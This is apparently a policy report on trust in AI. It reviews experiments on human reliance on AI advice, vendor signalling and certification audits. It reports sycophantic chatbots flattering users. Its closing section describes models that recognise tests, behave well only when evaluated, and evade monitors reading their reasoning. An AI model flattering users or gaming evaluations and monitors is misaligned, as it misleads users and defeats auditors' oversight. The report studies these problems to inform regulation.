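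The 199 people in the analysis looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people who were shown its advice right away followed it in 64% of cases, compared with 48% for people in the three slower designs. The share who found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice was 8% in the first group and 27% in the slower designs, still well below the 49% that people achieved on the same meals without any AI.

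Overall accuracy was about the same with the slower designs (57%) as with the faster ones (56%). These figures imply that, when the AI's advice was good, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of cases if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% if they had to think first. Forced thinking therefore raised accuracy by 19 points in the quarter of cases where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five points in the rest. If those rates stayed the same, forced thinking would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if following wrong advice did far more harm than ignoring right advice, as may be true of an order to demolish a building.

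Users found the slower designs more complex. When the AI's advice was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. People who trusted the AI more also followed its wrong advice on ingredients more often, but they did not follow its right advice significantly more often.

People who enjoy effortful thinking followed wrong advice in 57% of cases with the slower designs, down from 77%, but they also trusted and liked these designs less. Among people who do not enjoy it, neither the ratings nor the rate of following wrong advice changed significantly. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forced thinking could widen the gap between the two groups, because it mostly helped those who were already better at the task.

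### Practice with feedback, and warnings

People usually learn whom to trust by finding out who was right, but most experiments on AI advice give them little chance to do so. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined 74 studies and found that the typical one was a single session of about 30 cases without practice or feedback. Only ten studies told any participants whether their answers were right.

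Studies that gave users both explanations and feedback tended to find that people with AI outperformed whichever did better alone, people or AI, while studies that gave explanations without feedback found that people with AI did worse. This is probably because users who never learn the right answer cannot tell which explanations to believe.

The evidence is tentative. Only 24 results came from groups with both explanations and feedback, and their average could have been zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which gave participants feedback after every answer, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but those who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only confidence scores.

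Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A hospital learns from a biopsy whether a suspicious shadow was a tumour, but it does not biopsy patients whose scans look clear. If a radiologist and her AI tool both miss a tumour, she may hear of it two years later or never, so she could come to believe that the tool misses nothing. Practice on old scans with known outcomes would avoid this problem, but it would take time away from current patients.

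A warning is easier to provide than practice, but one that appears on every piece of advice doesn't help users tell which advice is wrong. Suppose a hospital's tool is right in 80 of its 100 disagreements with a radiologist, who cannot tell its good advice from its bad and follows it 70% of the time. She can expect to make the right call in 62 of those cases. If a general warning makes her follow the tool only half the time, she can expect 50. Suppose instead that the warning is specific to children's scans, which account for 20 of the disagreements and 15 of the tool's errors. If she overrules the tool on all of those and still follows it 70% of the time on the rest, she can expect 69.

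The example assumes that the hospital knows where the tool fails and that the radiologist acts on the warning. Some evidence suggests that specific warnings can work. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Tobias Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance on a control task. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, cues about the likely accuracy of advice raised physicians' scores.

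### When people with AI beat the better of the two

Most of these designs are meant to let people and AI correct each other's mistakes. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put results from different tasks on the same scale, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a value of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

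People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. People with AI did worse than the better of the two on tasks where they chose between fixed options. Their results were significantly better than this on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, although the average gain over the better of the two could have been due to chance.

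The results depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One series of experiments with the same design shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

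The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. They had AI agents find and read the studies, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI alone.

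In the update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This does not contradict the findings of Bansal and colleagues, since people may have followed a stronger AI more often. Results were better on both comparisons when people and AI did different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these patterns as ideas for new experiments, because the studies differed in many ways.

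The averages also conceal large differences between experiments. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that GPT-4o alone got 71% of a set of problems right, more than the average person, and that people working with it did better still. Even people working with a much weaker model, which got 39% right alone, did substantially better than people alone.

As AI systems improve, they will more often outperform people. When they do, letting the AI decide alone is more accurate on average. A hospital or a court may have legal or moral reasons to keep a person in charge, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that in such cases it is more useful to compare people working with AI to people working alone. But an official who requires human review for those reasons cannot assume that it also makes decisions more accurate.

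### Designs that users like and designs that help them

A comparison of the main results shows that a buyer who picked whichever of these designs users said they trusted most would often choose badly.

| Design | Trust, confidence or liking | Reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores (Zhang and colleagues) | Measured only through behaviour | Rose when the model was confident | No change |
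| Longer explanations (Steyvers and colleagues) | Confidence rose | Not compared | Not compared; no better at telling right answers from wrong |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence (Steyvers and colleagues, simulated) | Confidence fitted accuracy better | Not compared | No change |
| Explanations of the AI's answer (Bansal and colleagues) | Fewer users found explanations useful than found the AI useful | Rose, often for wrong advice too | No gain over confidence scores |
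| Highlighted routes on large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Not compared | Fell when the AI was wrong | Rose |
| Thinking first (Buçinca and colleagues) | Fell among people who enjoy thinking | Fell when the AI was wrong | Better when the AI was wrong, unchanged overall |

Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations written by an expert, which included arguments for a second answer when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of users who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only confidence scores. The gap was 16 points on the book reviews and 18 on the logic questions. Accuracy did not rise significantly on any of the three tasks, so anyone relying on a satisfaction survey would have seen a benefit from the more expensive design that did not show up in accuracy.

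The opposite error occurred with designs that forced people to think. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, average trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 with these slower designs, while the share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose from 8% to 29%. If a government document told agencies to choose the system their staff trusted most, an agency with staff like these would reject the designs that helped them catch errors.

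The conflict does not always appear. In the whole sample, the fall in trust was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and in the earlier test with fake hotel reviews, highlighting improved people's use of the advice while their trust stayed the same. The experiments do show that a trust score cannot replace a measure of accuracy, because either can rise without the other.

A defender of trust scores could reply that a design can't help people who dislike it and refuse to use it. Buçinca and colleagues concede that users may resist forced thinking. This is a good reason to ask staff what they think of a system before buying it, but a weaker reason to let their answers determine the choice, particularly where mistakes would harm patients or claimants who were never asked.

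### From the laboratory to work

Low stakes probably make people in experiments more careless than they would be at work. In the maze experiments, people checked more when they had more to gain. Many of these studies also used online workers, who gained less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues. But the trials with physicians and radiologists show that higher stakes and professional training do not remove the problem.

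Experiments also seem easier than work in other ways. Participants usually have one task and no queue of patients. The AI they use is also wrong unusually often (in 16% to 50% of cases in the main experiments described here), which may keep them more alert than they would be at work.

Little is known about whether any of these effects last. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their results do not show how working with AI affects learning or skills over time, and a session of 30 cases is too short to show this. People who have to record a first answer may do so carefully at first but carelessly within days. Records of real conversations with chatbots cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what users typed next and mostly do not show what users believed or later decided.

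Time also limits how far a workplace can copy an experiment. A 30-second wait before each of 120 scans would take an hour of a radiologist's day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forms of forced thinking only some of the time, and confidence scores could help to choose the cases. In the review tasks that Bansal and colleagues used, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half of cases with the lower scores. Delaying only those cases would have covered the seven errors in half the time, but the user would have seen the eighth with a high score and no delay.

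## When a trust target rewards manufactured confidence

Someone who chooses an AI system by how much users trust it may accidentally pick a worse design. An organisation that gains from being trusted may deliberately raise trust without improving its system, because many things that affect trust are easier to change than a system's quality. Experiments have identified several, including selective explanations, flattery and the promise of a human reviewer.

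### Raising trust without improving the system

To find out whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and his co-authors proposed changing a system's quality and seeing whether trust changes with it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) instead kept the system the same and changed how they explained it. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a judge should consider when deciding on bail. The students mostly ruled out race and gender, and most wanted the judge to consider previous jail time and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender, ignored the two facts most students wanted considered, and predicted with about 83% accuracy whether defendants would flee or commit another crime.

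Next, 41 of the students saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the rules, 9.1% said they would. The share was 70% among those whose explanation left out race and gender, and 88% among those whose explanation left out race and gender but included jail time and missed court dates. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is too wide for a few unusual answers to explain.

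The misleading explanations matched the model's predictions for more than 97% of defendants, because other facts, such as a postcode, can stand in for race. A buyer who checked only whether the explanations predicted the model's output would have accepted them. Lakkaraju and Bastani also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most of them still trusted the model. Letting people ask their own questions may work better. Of six other students who could explore different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, only one trusted the model.

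Flattery can raise trust too. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or praises them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

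In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to treat the user's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. In the first experiment, participants who were told they were right rated both the AI's capability and reliability and its morality and integrity 6% higher. In the second, those ratings were 8% and 9% higher, respectively. Participants who were told they were right were also 13% more willing to use the AI again. They were less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones.

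The first experiment is better evidence that trust can rise while quality falls, because the forum's verdict gives some basis for calling the flattering answer wrong. In the second, nobody knew who had been at fault, and the comparison model was told to find fault with the user. Some of the difference in trust may therefore reflect annoyance at a harsh critic, a possibility that a third, neutral model could have tested. Participants did not seem to recognise the flattery, since they called the two versions objective about equally often. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model again made people less willing to take responsibility.

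A friendly tone had a similar effect on one kind of trust. In the first experiment, some answers included phrases such as "I'm here for you". When an answer did not take the reader's side, this tone raised ratings of the AI's morality by about 0.4 points on a 0-to-7 scale. Flattery without the friendly tone raised them by about 0.6, and the estimates suggest that combining the two added nothing. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research which found that an AI system's perceived warmth influenced trust more than its perceived competence did, and that warmth made people more inclined to accept answers when they were unsure.

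Few users mention warmth as a reason for trust or distrust. When participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) described their experience of a chatbot, only seven brought it up. Three liked it, including one who wrote that the chatbot's enthusiasm had contributed to their trust. The other four counted it against the chatbot, including one who complained that the chatbot had been cheerful and frequently wrong.

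Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, collected about 1,000 valid responses to questionnaires in which people read about a conflict and then an AI's answer to it. The answers ranged from criticism of the user, through neutral and mildly supportive replies, to effusive praise. Trust at first rose as the answers became more supportive, then fell. A developer who wanted as much trust as possible would therefore avoid the crudest flattery, but would still choose the most trusted answer, which may not be the most accurate.

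Organisations can also reassure people by promising that a human will check the system's work. In Aoki's study in Japan, such a promise raised trust in AI-assisted care plans, though people could not learn from it how often that human would find a mistake. Laux and colleagues warned that even an ineffective overseer may reassure people, but they had no direct evidence for this.

An experiment with 292 people makes the warning more plausible. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and this preference was seven percentage points stronger if they could adjust the recommendation afterwards. But they were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, and the final decisions were less accurate than if they had delegated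 them completely. The participants were overseeing decisions for themselves, so a trained caseworker might do better.

### A model of quality and signals

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer rewards some of a worker's tasks but cannot measure others. A school that pays teachers by test results may get better results but less of what the tests leave out. A much simpler model in the same tradition, with invented numbers, shows how a reward for trust might affect the vendor of the hospital's diagnostic tool.

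The vendor can put effort into quality, *q*, for example by testing the tool on scans from more makes of machine. It can also put effort into signals, *s*, such as a handsome screen or a promise of human review. The trust of its customers is

*T* = *aq* + *bs*

where *a* and *b* are the amounts by which a unit of each kind of effort raises trust. Each unit of trust is worth *v* to the vendor, perhaps in sales or in payments from an official whose target is to raise trust. Effort becomes more expensive as the vendor uses up the easy improvements, so quality costs *cq*²/2 and signals cost *ds*²/2. The vendor chooses *q* and *s* to maximise

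*v*(*aq* + *bs*) − *cq*²/2 − *ds*²/2

It should add effort of each kind until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For quality, a little more earns *va* per unit and costs *cq* per unit. The same reasoning applies to signals, so the best choices are

*q* = *va*/*c* and *s* = *vb*/*d*

Suppose that *v* = 10, that customers notice signals more easily than quality (*a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.6), and that signals are cheaper (*c* = 4, *d* = 1). The vendor then chooses *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 6. Trust is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 6 = 3.7, of which 97% comes from signals. The imbalance is so large because the vendor puts more effort into what customers notice more easily, and each unit of that effort also produces more trust. In general, the ratio of trust from signals to trust from quality is (*b*/*a*)² × (*c*/*d*), which is 36 here.

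Now suppose the hospital starts checking the tool's findings against biopsy results and pays less attention to how the tool looks, so that *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.1. The vendor responds with *q* = 1.5 and *s* = 1, and trust falls to 1.0. Quality has tripled, but an official with a target for trust would report a fall of almost three-quarters.

The fall comes entirely from the weaker signals. If the checks had made quality more visible without weakening the signals, trust would have risen to 4.5. The official would therefore have good reason to support publishing test results, but also to oppose rules against misleading advertising. With signals as weak as the checks leave them, trust would return to 3.7 only if *a* reached 1.2, six times its original value.

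Trust targets do improve quality a little, but they can raise customers' confidence much more. If the official doubled the reward for trust to *v* = 20 without any checks, the vendor would double its effort on quality from 0.5 to 1. Trust would rise from 3.7 to 7.4, but only 0.1 of that increase would come from better quality.

Even this small gain can disappear if the vendor is short of staff. At the original settings, the vendor wants to use a total of 6.5 units of effort. If its staff can supply only four, it profits most by putting all four into signals and none into quality, because even the last bit of effort on signals earns as much, after costs, as the first bit on quality would. Here the reward for signals draws effort away from quality, which is closer to the problem Holmström and Milgrom studied.

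The model doesn't allow for informative signals. A vendor with a good tool has less to fear from a public trial than one with a bad tool, so agreeing to a trial is some evidence of quality. The model also assumes that every extra unit of signalling adds the same amount of trust, which Yu and Rau's results on heavy flattery contradict.

### When manufactured confidence pays

In the model, signals bring the vendor more trust than quality does when quality is hard to see and signals are cheap and persuasive. Poor quality also harms someone the vendor's calculation leaves out, the patient whose tumour the tool misses. If she learns of the missed tumour years later, or never connects it with the tool, the vendor loses little by neglecting quality.

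A regulator, a professional body or someone else might notice that the hospital's trust rested on signals. That is less likely if the same organisation must both judge the technology and promote it, because an official responsible for both would have to report that her own campaign had persuaded people to trust a poor product.

Chatbots that give personal advice fit this description. Nobody can easily tell whether advice about a quarrel was good, and a developer can make a model more agreeable with one sentence of instructions. Much of the harm falls on the other person in the quarrel, who is waiting for an apology and never sees the conversation with the chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, the flattering model was less likely to mention that person or their point of view.

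Companies that sell chatbots also judge them, partly by what users like. Cheng and colleagues note that developers currently optimise models for users' immediate satisfaction. Participants in both experiments rated the flattering answers 9% higher in quality, so training on such ratings would favour flattery even if no one at the company intended it. Optimising for such ratings is close to having a trust target, although the developer might think of it as measuring quality. Cheng and colleagues recommend that developers also consider longer-term benefits to users and effects on their relationships, which are harder to measure than end-of-chat ratings.

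### Ethics washing in Brussels

CDEI warned of ethics washing by companies that use assurance to look good. Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI, had accused the Commission of something similar in 2019. In extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that talk of trustworthy AI was really about developing future markets, and that ethical debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". He considered the guidelines deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject.

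The circumstances in 2019 support part of the charge. Principles cost much less than inspections, citizens could not see whether companies followed them, and the Commission was encouraging the use of AI while also deciding what would count as trustworthy. Laux and colleagues note that where no law applies, developers can also go "framework shopping", choosing whichever ethical framework suits their commercial interests. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* warns that organisations can use principles to claim legitimacy without meaningfully changing their practices.

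The EU later adopted a binding law with bans and requirements for high-risk systems. This counts against Metzinger's interpretation, because such a law is a burdensome way to make an investment strategy look good. But the EU has since postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so many of the checks that should justify the language of trustworthy AI do not yet apply, more than seven years after it entered official use. Metzinger's charge is more convincing as a warning about that delay than as a description of everyone's motives.

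Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, explains how a vague label can be politically useful without anyone lying. Companies can take "trustworthy" to mean technically robust, while ethicists and lawyers take it to mean ethical and lawful, so they can all support the same document. Bareis calls the label an "empty signifier", a term from political theory for a word that unites people with different interests because its meaning is open. Bareis also finds the EU's reasoning slightly circular, because the EU presents its whole system of conformity checks as trustworthy without defining trust.

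Bareis also gives evidence that the interests behind the label had unequal resources. Technology companies spent more than €97 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, according to a 2021 report that Bareis cites, which was more than the pharmaceutical, fossil fuel, finance or chemical industries spent. This spending is evidence that the companies tried to influence rules, but not that the word "trustworthy" misled anyone. Still, Bareis thinks that if people came to see the label as a way to hide who gained from the rules, their trust in AI and its regulators could suffer badly. Bareis proposes that politicians openly state the trade-offs in each choice, for example when a more explainable system is less accurate.

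### Trust as "Nordic gold"

Governments may also treat trust as something they already own and can use. Krüger and Wilson (2022), in *The problem with trust*, examined over 100 publications on AI and society, including 29 government strategies and white papers. They argue that writers increasingly treat the public's trust as a commodity, partly because machine learning needs large amounts of data and people who trust a service will supply it. People used to think of trust as a reward for good government, but many of these documents treat it as a resource for other purposes, such as economic growth.

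Their clearest examples are Nordic. In 2017 the Nordic Council of Ministers described trust as "a type of gold" for its countries. In its 2020 national AI strategy, Norway presented high public trust as part of its identity and hoped that leading in trustworthy AI would give it an advantage in global competition. Denmark argued in its 2019 strategy that widespread internet use and high mutual trust gave it a good basis for introducing AI.

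These strategies are not clear cases of manufactured confidence, since Nordic governments may well have earned their citizens' trust and Norway said it wanted AI to be trustworthy. Their weakness is that they move from trusting one thing to trusting another. A Dane's trust in her neighbours and the tax office gives her little evidence about a new system for scoring benefit claims. If she accepts the system because of that trust, the government has gained her confidence without having to show that the system works.

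Nordic social trust may also carry over to AI less readily than the strategies suggest. Finland, another Nordic country, had the lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in 2024 and 2025. Finns seem to trust one another without extending that trust to AI. This is reassuring for people worried about blind trust, though it will disappoint those who counted on social trust as a national asset.

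Krüger and Wilson acknowledge that they chose their documents selectively. They studied how people write about trust, not what governments then did. They also object to the words "overtrust" and "undertrust", which in their view wrongly suggest that trust can be weighed like the ingredients of a cake. This criticism is fair for attempts to find the right amount of trust in AI for a whole country. It applies less to a hospital that counts how often its radiologists follow wrong advice from one tool, because the task and the right answer are known.

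A private company can gain unearned trust more directly. In an undated commentary, Gry Hasselbalch, who was a member of the same expert group as Metzinger, and Søe point out that people may trust a developer simply because it excels at public relations. They conclude that attention should shift from whether people trust a company to the company's practices and business model. That would change what officials measure, even if every document kept the word "trustworthy".

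### What pushes vendors towards quality

Manufactured confidence is risky for those who rely on it. A vendor that sells to the same hospitals every year must satisfy customers who have used its product. Suppose that half of the vendor's income comes from new customers, who judge as in the original example, and half from renewals by customers who have learned to recognize quality and ignore most signals (*a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.1). The vendor would then double its effort on quality, from 0.5 to 1, and cut its effort on signals from 6 to 3.5.

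This works only if customers learn from experience. The participants Cheng and colleagues' chatbot had flattered were the most willing to return to it, so repeat business would have rewarded the flattering version. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for better evidence. Bareis cites a German study in which users valued transparency in AI assistants, but a high level of it barely made up for a price of €1.99 a month.

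Bad publicity can counter flattery faster than experience does. Cheng and colleagues mention an update to GPT-4o that provoked a public backlash for being "overly sycophantic", as one would expect from Yu and Rau's findings on heavy flattery. Publicity is less effective against subtler flattery because users have to notice it before they can complain. It can also hurt the wrong companies. Laux and colleagues report a concern that people who see an AI system make mistakes may come to distrust others that are largely reliable. A vendor has less reason to avoid such damage if it knows its competitors will share it.

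Liability makes a vendor pay for harm to people who never chose its product. If each unit of effort on quality saved the vendor 4 in expected compensation, it would choose *q* = (10 × 0.2 + 4)/4 = 1.5, the same as after the hospital's checks. It would still put 6 units of effort into signals. Patients would be safer, but customers would keep trusting the tool mainly for the wrong reasons. Liability also depends on victims discovering what went wrong and proving it. A patient with medical records might manage this, but someone who never got an apology because a chatbot advised against it would be unlikely to win compensation.

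Regulators can make false signals more expensive. If the risk of penalties tripled the vendor's cost of producing signals (*d* = 3), the vendor would cut its effort on them from 6 to 2. It would put more effort into quality only if signals had been using staff who could now work on the tool.

| Change to the original example | Effort on quality | Effort on signals | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 6 | 3.7 |
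| Quality easier to see, signals weaker | 1.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Quality easier to see, signals as strong as before | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Half of income from experienced customers | 1 | 3.5 | 1.6 (average) |
| Liability for harm | 1.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
| Signals three times as expensive | 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |

Effort on quality is 1.5 in three of these cases, but trust ranges from 1.0 to 4.5. Someone who saw only the last column could not tell which changes had made patients safer.

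The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices, and can issue subpoenas to demand evidence. For example, it could subpoena an AI company's records of safety incidents. A subpoena does not imply that the company deceived anyone.

Inquiries of this kind can let officials compare a company's public statements about safety with its internal records, which customers cannot do. The prospect of that comparison should discourage companies from making claims they cannot support. It could also lead cautious lawyers to advise companies to publish less about safety, including things that are true. Customers would then see fewer false claims, but they would also find it harder to judge quality.

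## Audits, certificates and protected distrust as grounds for trust

The FTC can make a company hand over its records, but the people who depend on AI systems have no such power, and few could interpret the records anyway. A patient cannot test the hospital's diagnostic tool, so her trust must rest on someone who can, such as an auditor. Because auditors also fail, some scholars would rather give people safe ways to act on their distrust.

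### From a test to a reason for trust

An auditor can give people good grounds for trust in four steps:

1. Define a claim about a particular version of a system, its task and the people it serves.
2. Test the claim against criteria set beforehand.
3. Report the result in terms that the people who rely on the system can understand.
4. Withdraw the certificate when the claim stops being true.

For the hospital's tool, the claim might be that version 4 finds at least 90% of tumours on adults' chest scans from three makes of machine. The auditor runs the tool on scans with known biopsy results that the vendor has never seen. She reports the result in a form that radiologists can use, and adds that she has not tested the tool on children. When the vendor ships version 5, the certificate lapses until she has tested the new version. The patient will never see an error rate, so when the tool gets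 worse, her trust will fall only if the auditor notices and tells the hospital.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme much like this, the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation runs. A company asks for an audit of a digital service, such as a chatbot. Outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction, and a separate committee reviews their report. The company must fix any faults before it receives the label. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. If checks are a year apart, a fault that appears at a random time will go unnoticed for six months on average unless someone reports it, which is slow for software that a vendor may update every month.

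### When a certificate is informative

A certificate is evidence of quality only if it is harder for bad systems to get than for good ones. Suppose that 60 of the 100 diagnostic tools on the market are good, and that 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones obtain a certificate. Of the 66 certified tools, 54, or 82%, are good. Of the 34 tools without a certificate, only six are good. If 90% of the bad tools also obtained one, 60% of certified tools would be good, the same as in the whole market, and a hospital would learn nothing about a tool's quality by checking for a certificate.

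In general, where *g* is the share of good tools that get the certificate and *b* the share of bad ones,

odds that a certified tool is good = odds that any tool is good × (*g* ÷ *b*)

In the example, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5. The increase depends on the ratio *g*/*b*, so a strict auditor who fails many good tools may still be more informative than a lenient one.

Certification can screen out bad tools if they cost more to certify than good ones. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that educational qualifications can work in a similar way. Suppose that passing an audit costs the vendor of a good tool €100,000, while the vendor of a bad tool would have to spend €500,000 to repair it or hide its faults. If a certificate brings in €300,000 of extra sales, only the first vendor will apply. If the government then requires a certificate for every hospital contract, raising its value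 to €800,000, both will apply. Patients gain if the second vendor repairs its tool, but if it hides the faults, the certificate no longer separates good tools from bad. An official who makes certificates more valuable therefore needs to make cheating harder at the same time.

### Companies that choose and pay their assessors

When companies choose and pay their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient, because a company that expects to fail can hire someone else. Interviewees in Scharowski and colleagues' study saw this problem and wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess. But in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found mixed preferences between labels that companies award themselves and labels from third parties.

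An experiment in environmental regulation suggests that the interviewees were right to worry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared plants that kept this arrangement with plants that were randomly assigned an auditor. The randomly assigned auditors were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the checking all at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but AI regulators could copy all three.

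Independent assessors also need access to the systems they assess. According to the UK government's 2025 roadmap, assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, because clients worry about commercial secrets or never recorded the information. Access can range from a system's inner workings to its documentation alone. An auditor who sees only the documentation for a tumour-detection tool can confirm that the vendor wrote a testing plan, but not that the tool detects tumours. One remedy is a secure environment where outsiders can test a model without taking anything away, which the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted with Anthropic and OpenMined.

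The AI Act still allows developers of many high-risk systems to assess those systems themselves, without an outside assessor. A developer's declaration can be informative if lying is risky enough. If a false declaration earns a developer €2 million and the penalty is €10 million, lying is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is less than one in five. The CE marking on a self-assessed system is therefore informative only if inspectors are likely enough to catch false declarations, and the EU has postponed the duties that inspectors would enforce.

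### What a certificate leaves out

Many certificates cover how an organisation manages its AI systems rather than how well the systems work. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* compares ten governance instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The paper rates the standard as strong on assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gives it "None" for impact, so a company could meet every requirement and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

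The benefits office could probably earn a certificate of this kind while wrongly holding 11% of valid claims from people who had recently moved. It would need a register of risks, a named manager and a procedure for changing its software. The certificate still has some value, because an office that records and reviews every change is more likely to notice when an update makes the software worse. Testing the current version cannot ensure that, so claimants need both the certificate and test results.

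In its roadmap, the UK government considered certifying the people who carry out AI assurance, the processes they use and the firms that employ them. It left certification of AI products out of scope. A hospital might therefore learn that its auditor was well qualified without learning anything about the AI tool it uses.

### The 38% figure

Even a qualified and independent auditor may use poor tools. As evidence, the UK roadmap cites a finding that 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful metrics. The figure comes from Kaye and Dixon's *Risky Analysis* (2023), produced for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. They looked at more than 30 items, of which 18 met their definition of an AI governance tool. Seven of these "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that other researchers had criticised.

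Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is based on the "four-fifths rule" from American employment practice, under which the selection rate for one group should be at least 80% of the rate for another. This rule can mislead, as in the example of the benefits office. Its software immediately pays 89% of valid claims from people who recently moved and 99% of those from everyone else. The first rate is 90% of the second, so the software passes, although it is 11 times as likely to hold a valid claim from a recent mover as one from anyone else.

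The roadmap applies the figure to assurance tools on the market, which makes the finding sound broader than it was. Kaye and Dixon studied tools from governments and international bodies, not the services that assurance firms sell. One of the seven tools counted was an American government report that gave a fairness toolkit as an example. Another was an OECD catalogue, which they counted once although 15 of its entries involved the criticised methods. They did not measure how often anyone used the methods or whether harm followed. The sample was also so small that, even if the 18 tools had been selected at random, a result of seven would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 61%.

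The figure therefore doesn't measure the quality of the British assurance market. It does support a different worry, that government officials may recommend a doubtful method to thousands of organisations and, by doing so, assure them that it is sound.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An auditor assumes that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption is reasonable for the hospital's tool, which processes a scan the same way whether or not it is being tested. It is less safe for the most capable general-purpose models, which *Closing the AI Trust Gap* describes as increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has concluded that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough to hold its developer to account.

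A recent example is the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety test report OpenAI published with the model in November 2026. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 80% of test tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those. An auditor will see it break the rule in only 2% of tests. A second model that breaks the rule in 4% of tasks and never recognises a test will look twice as bad, so the certificate would favour the first model even though the second is much safer. Auditors can reduce the problem by drawing test cases from real use and monitoring models after release. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding, because it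 gives readers a reason to discount the company's other test results.

### Experiments with labels

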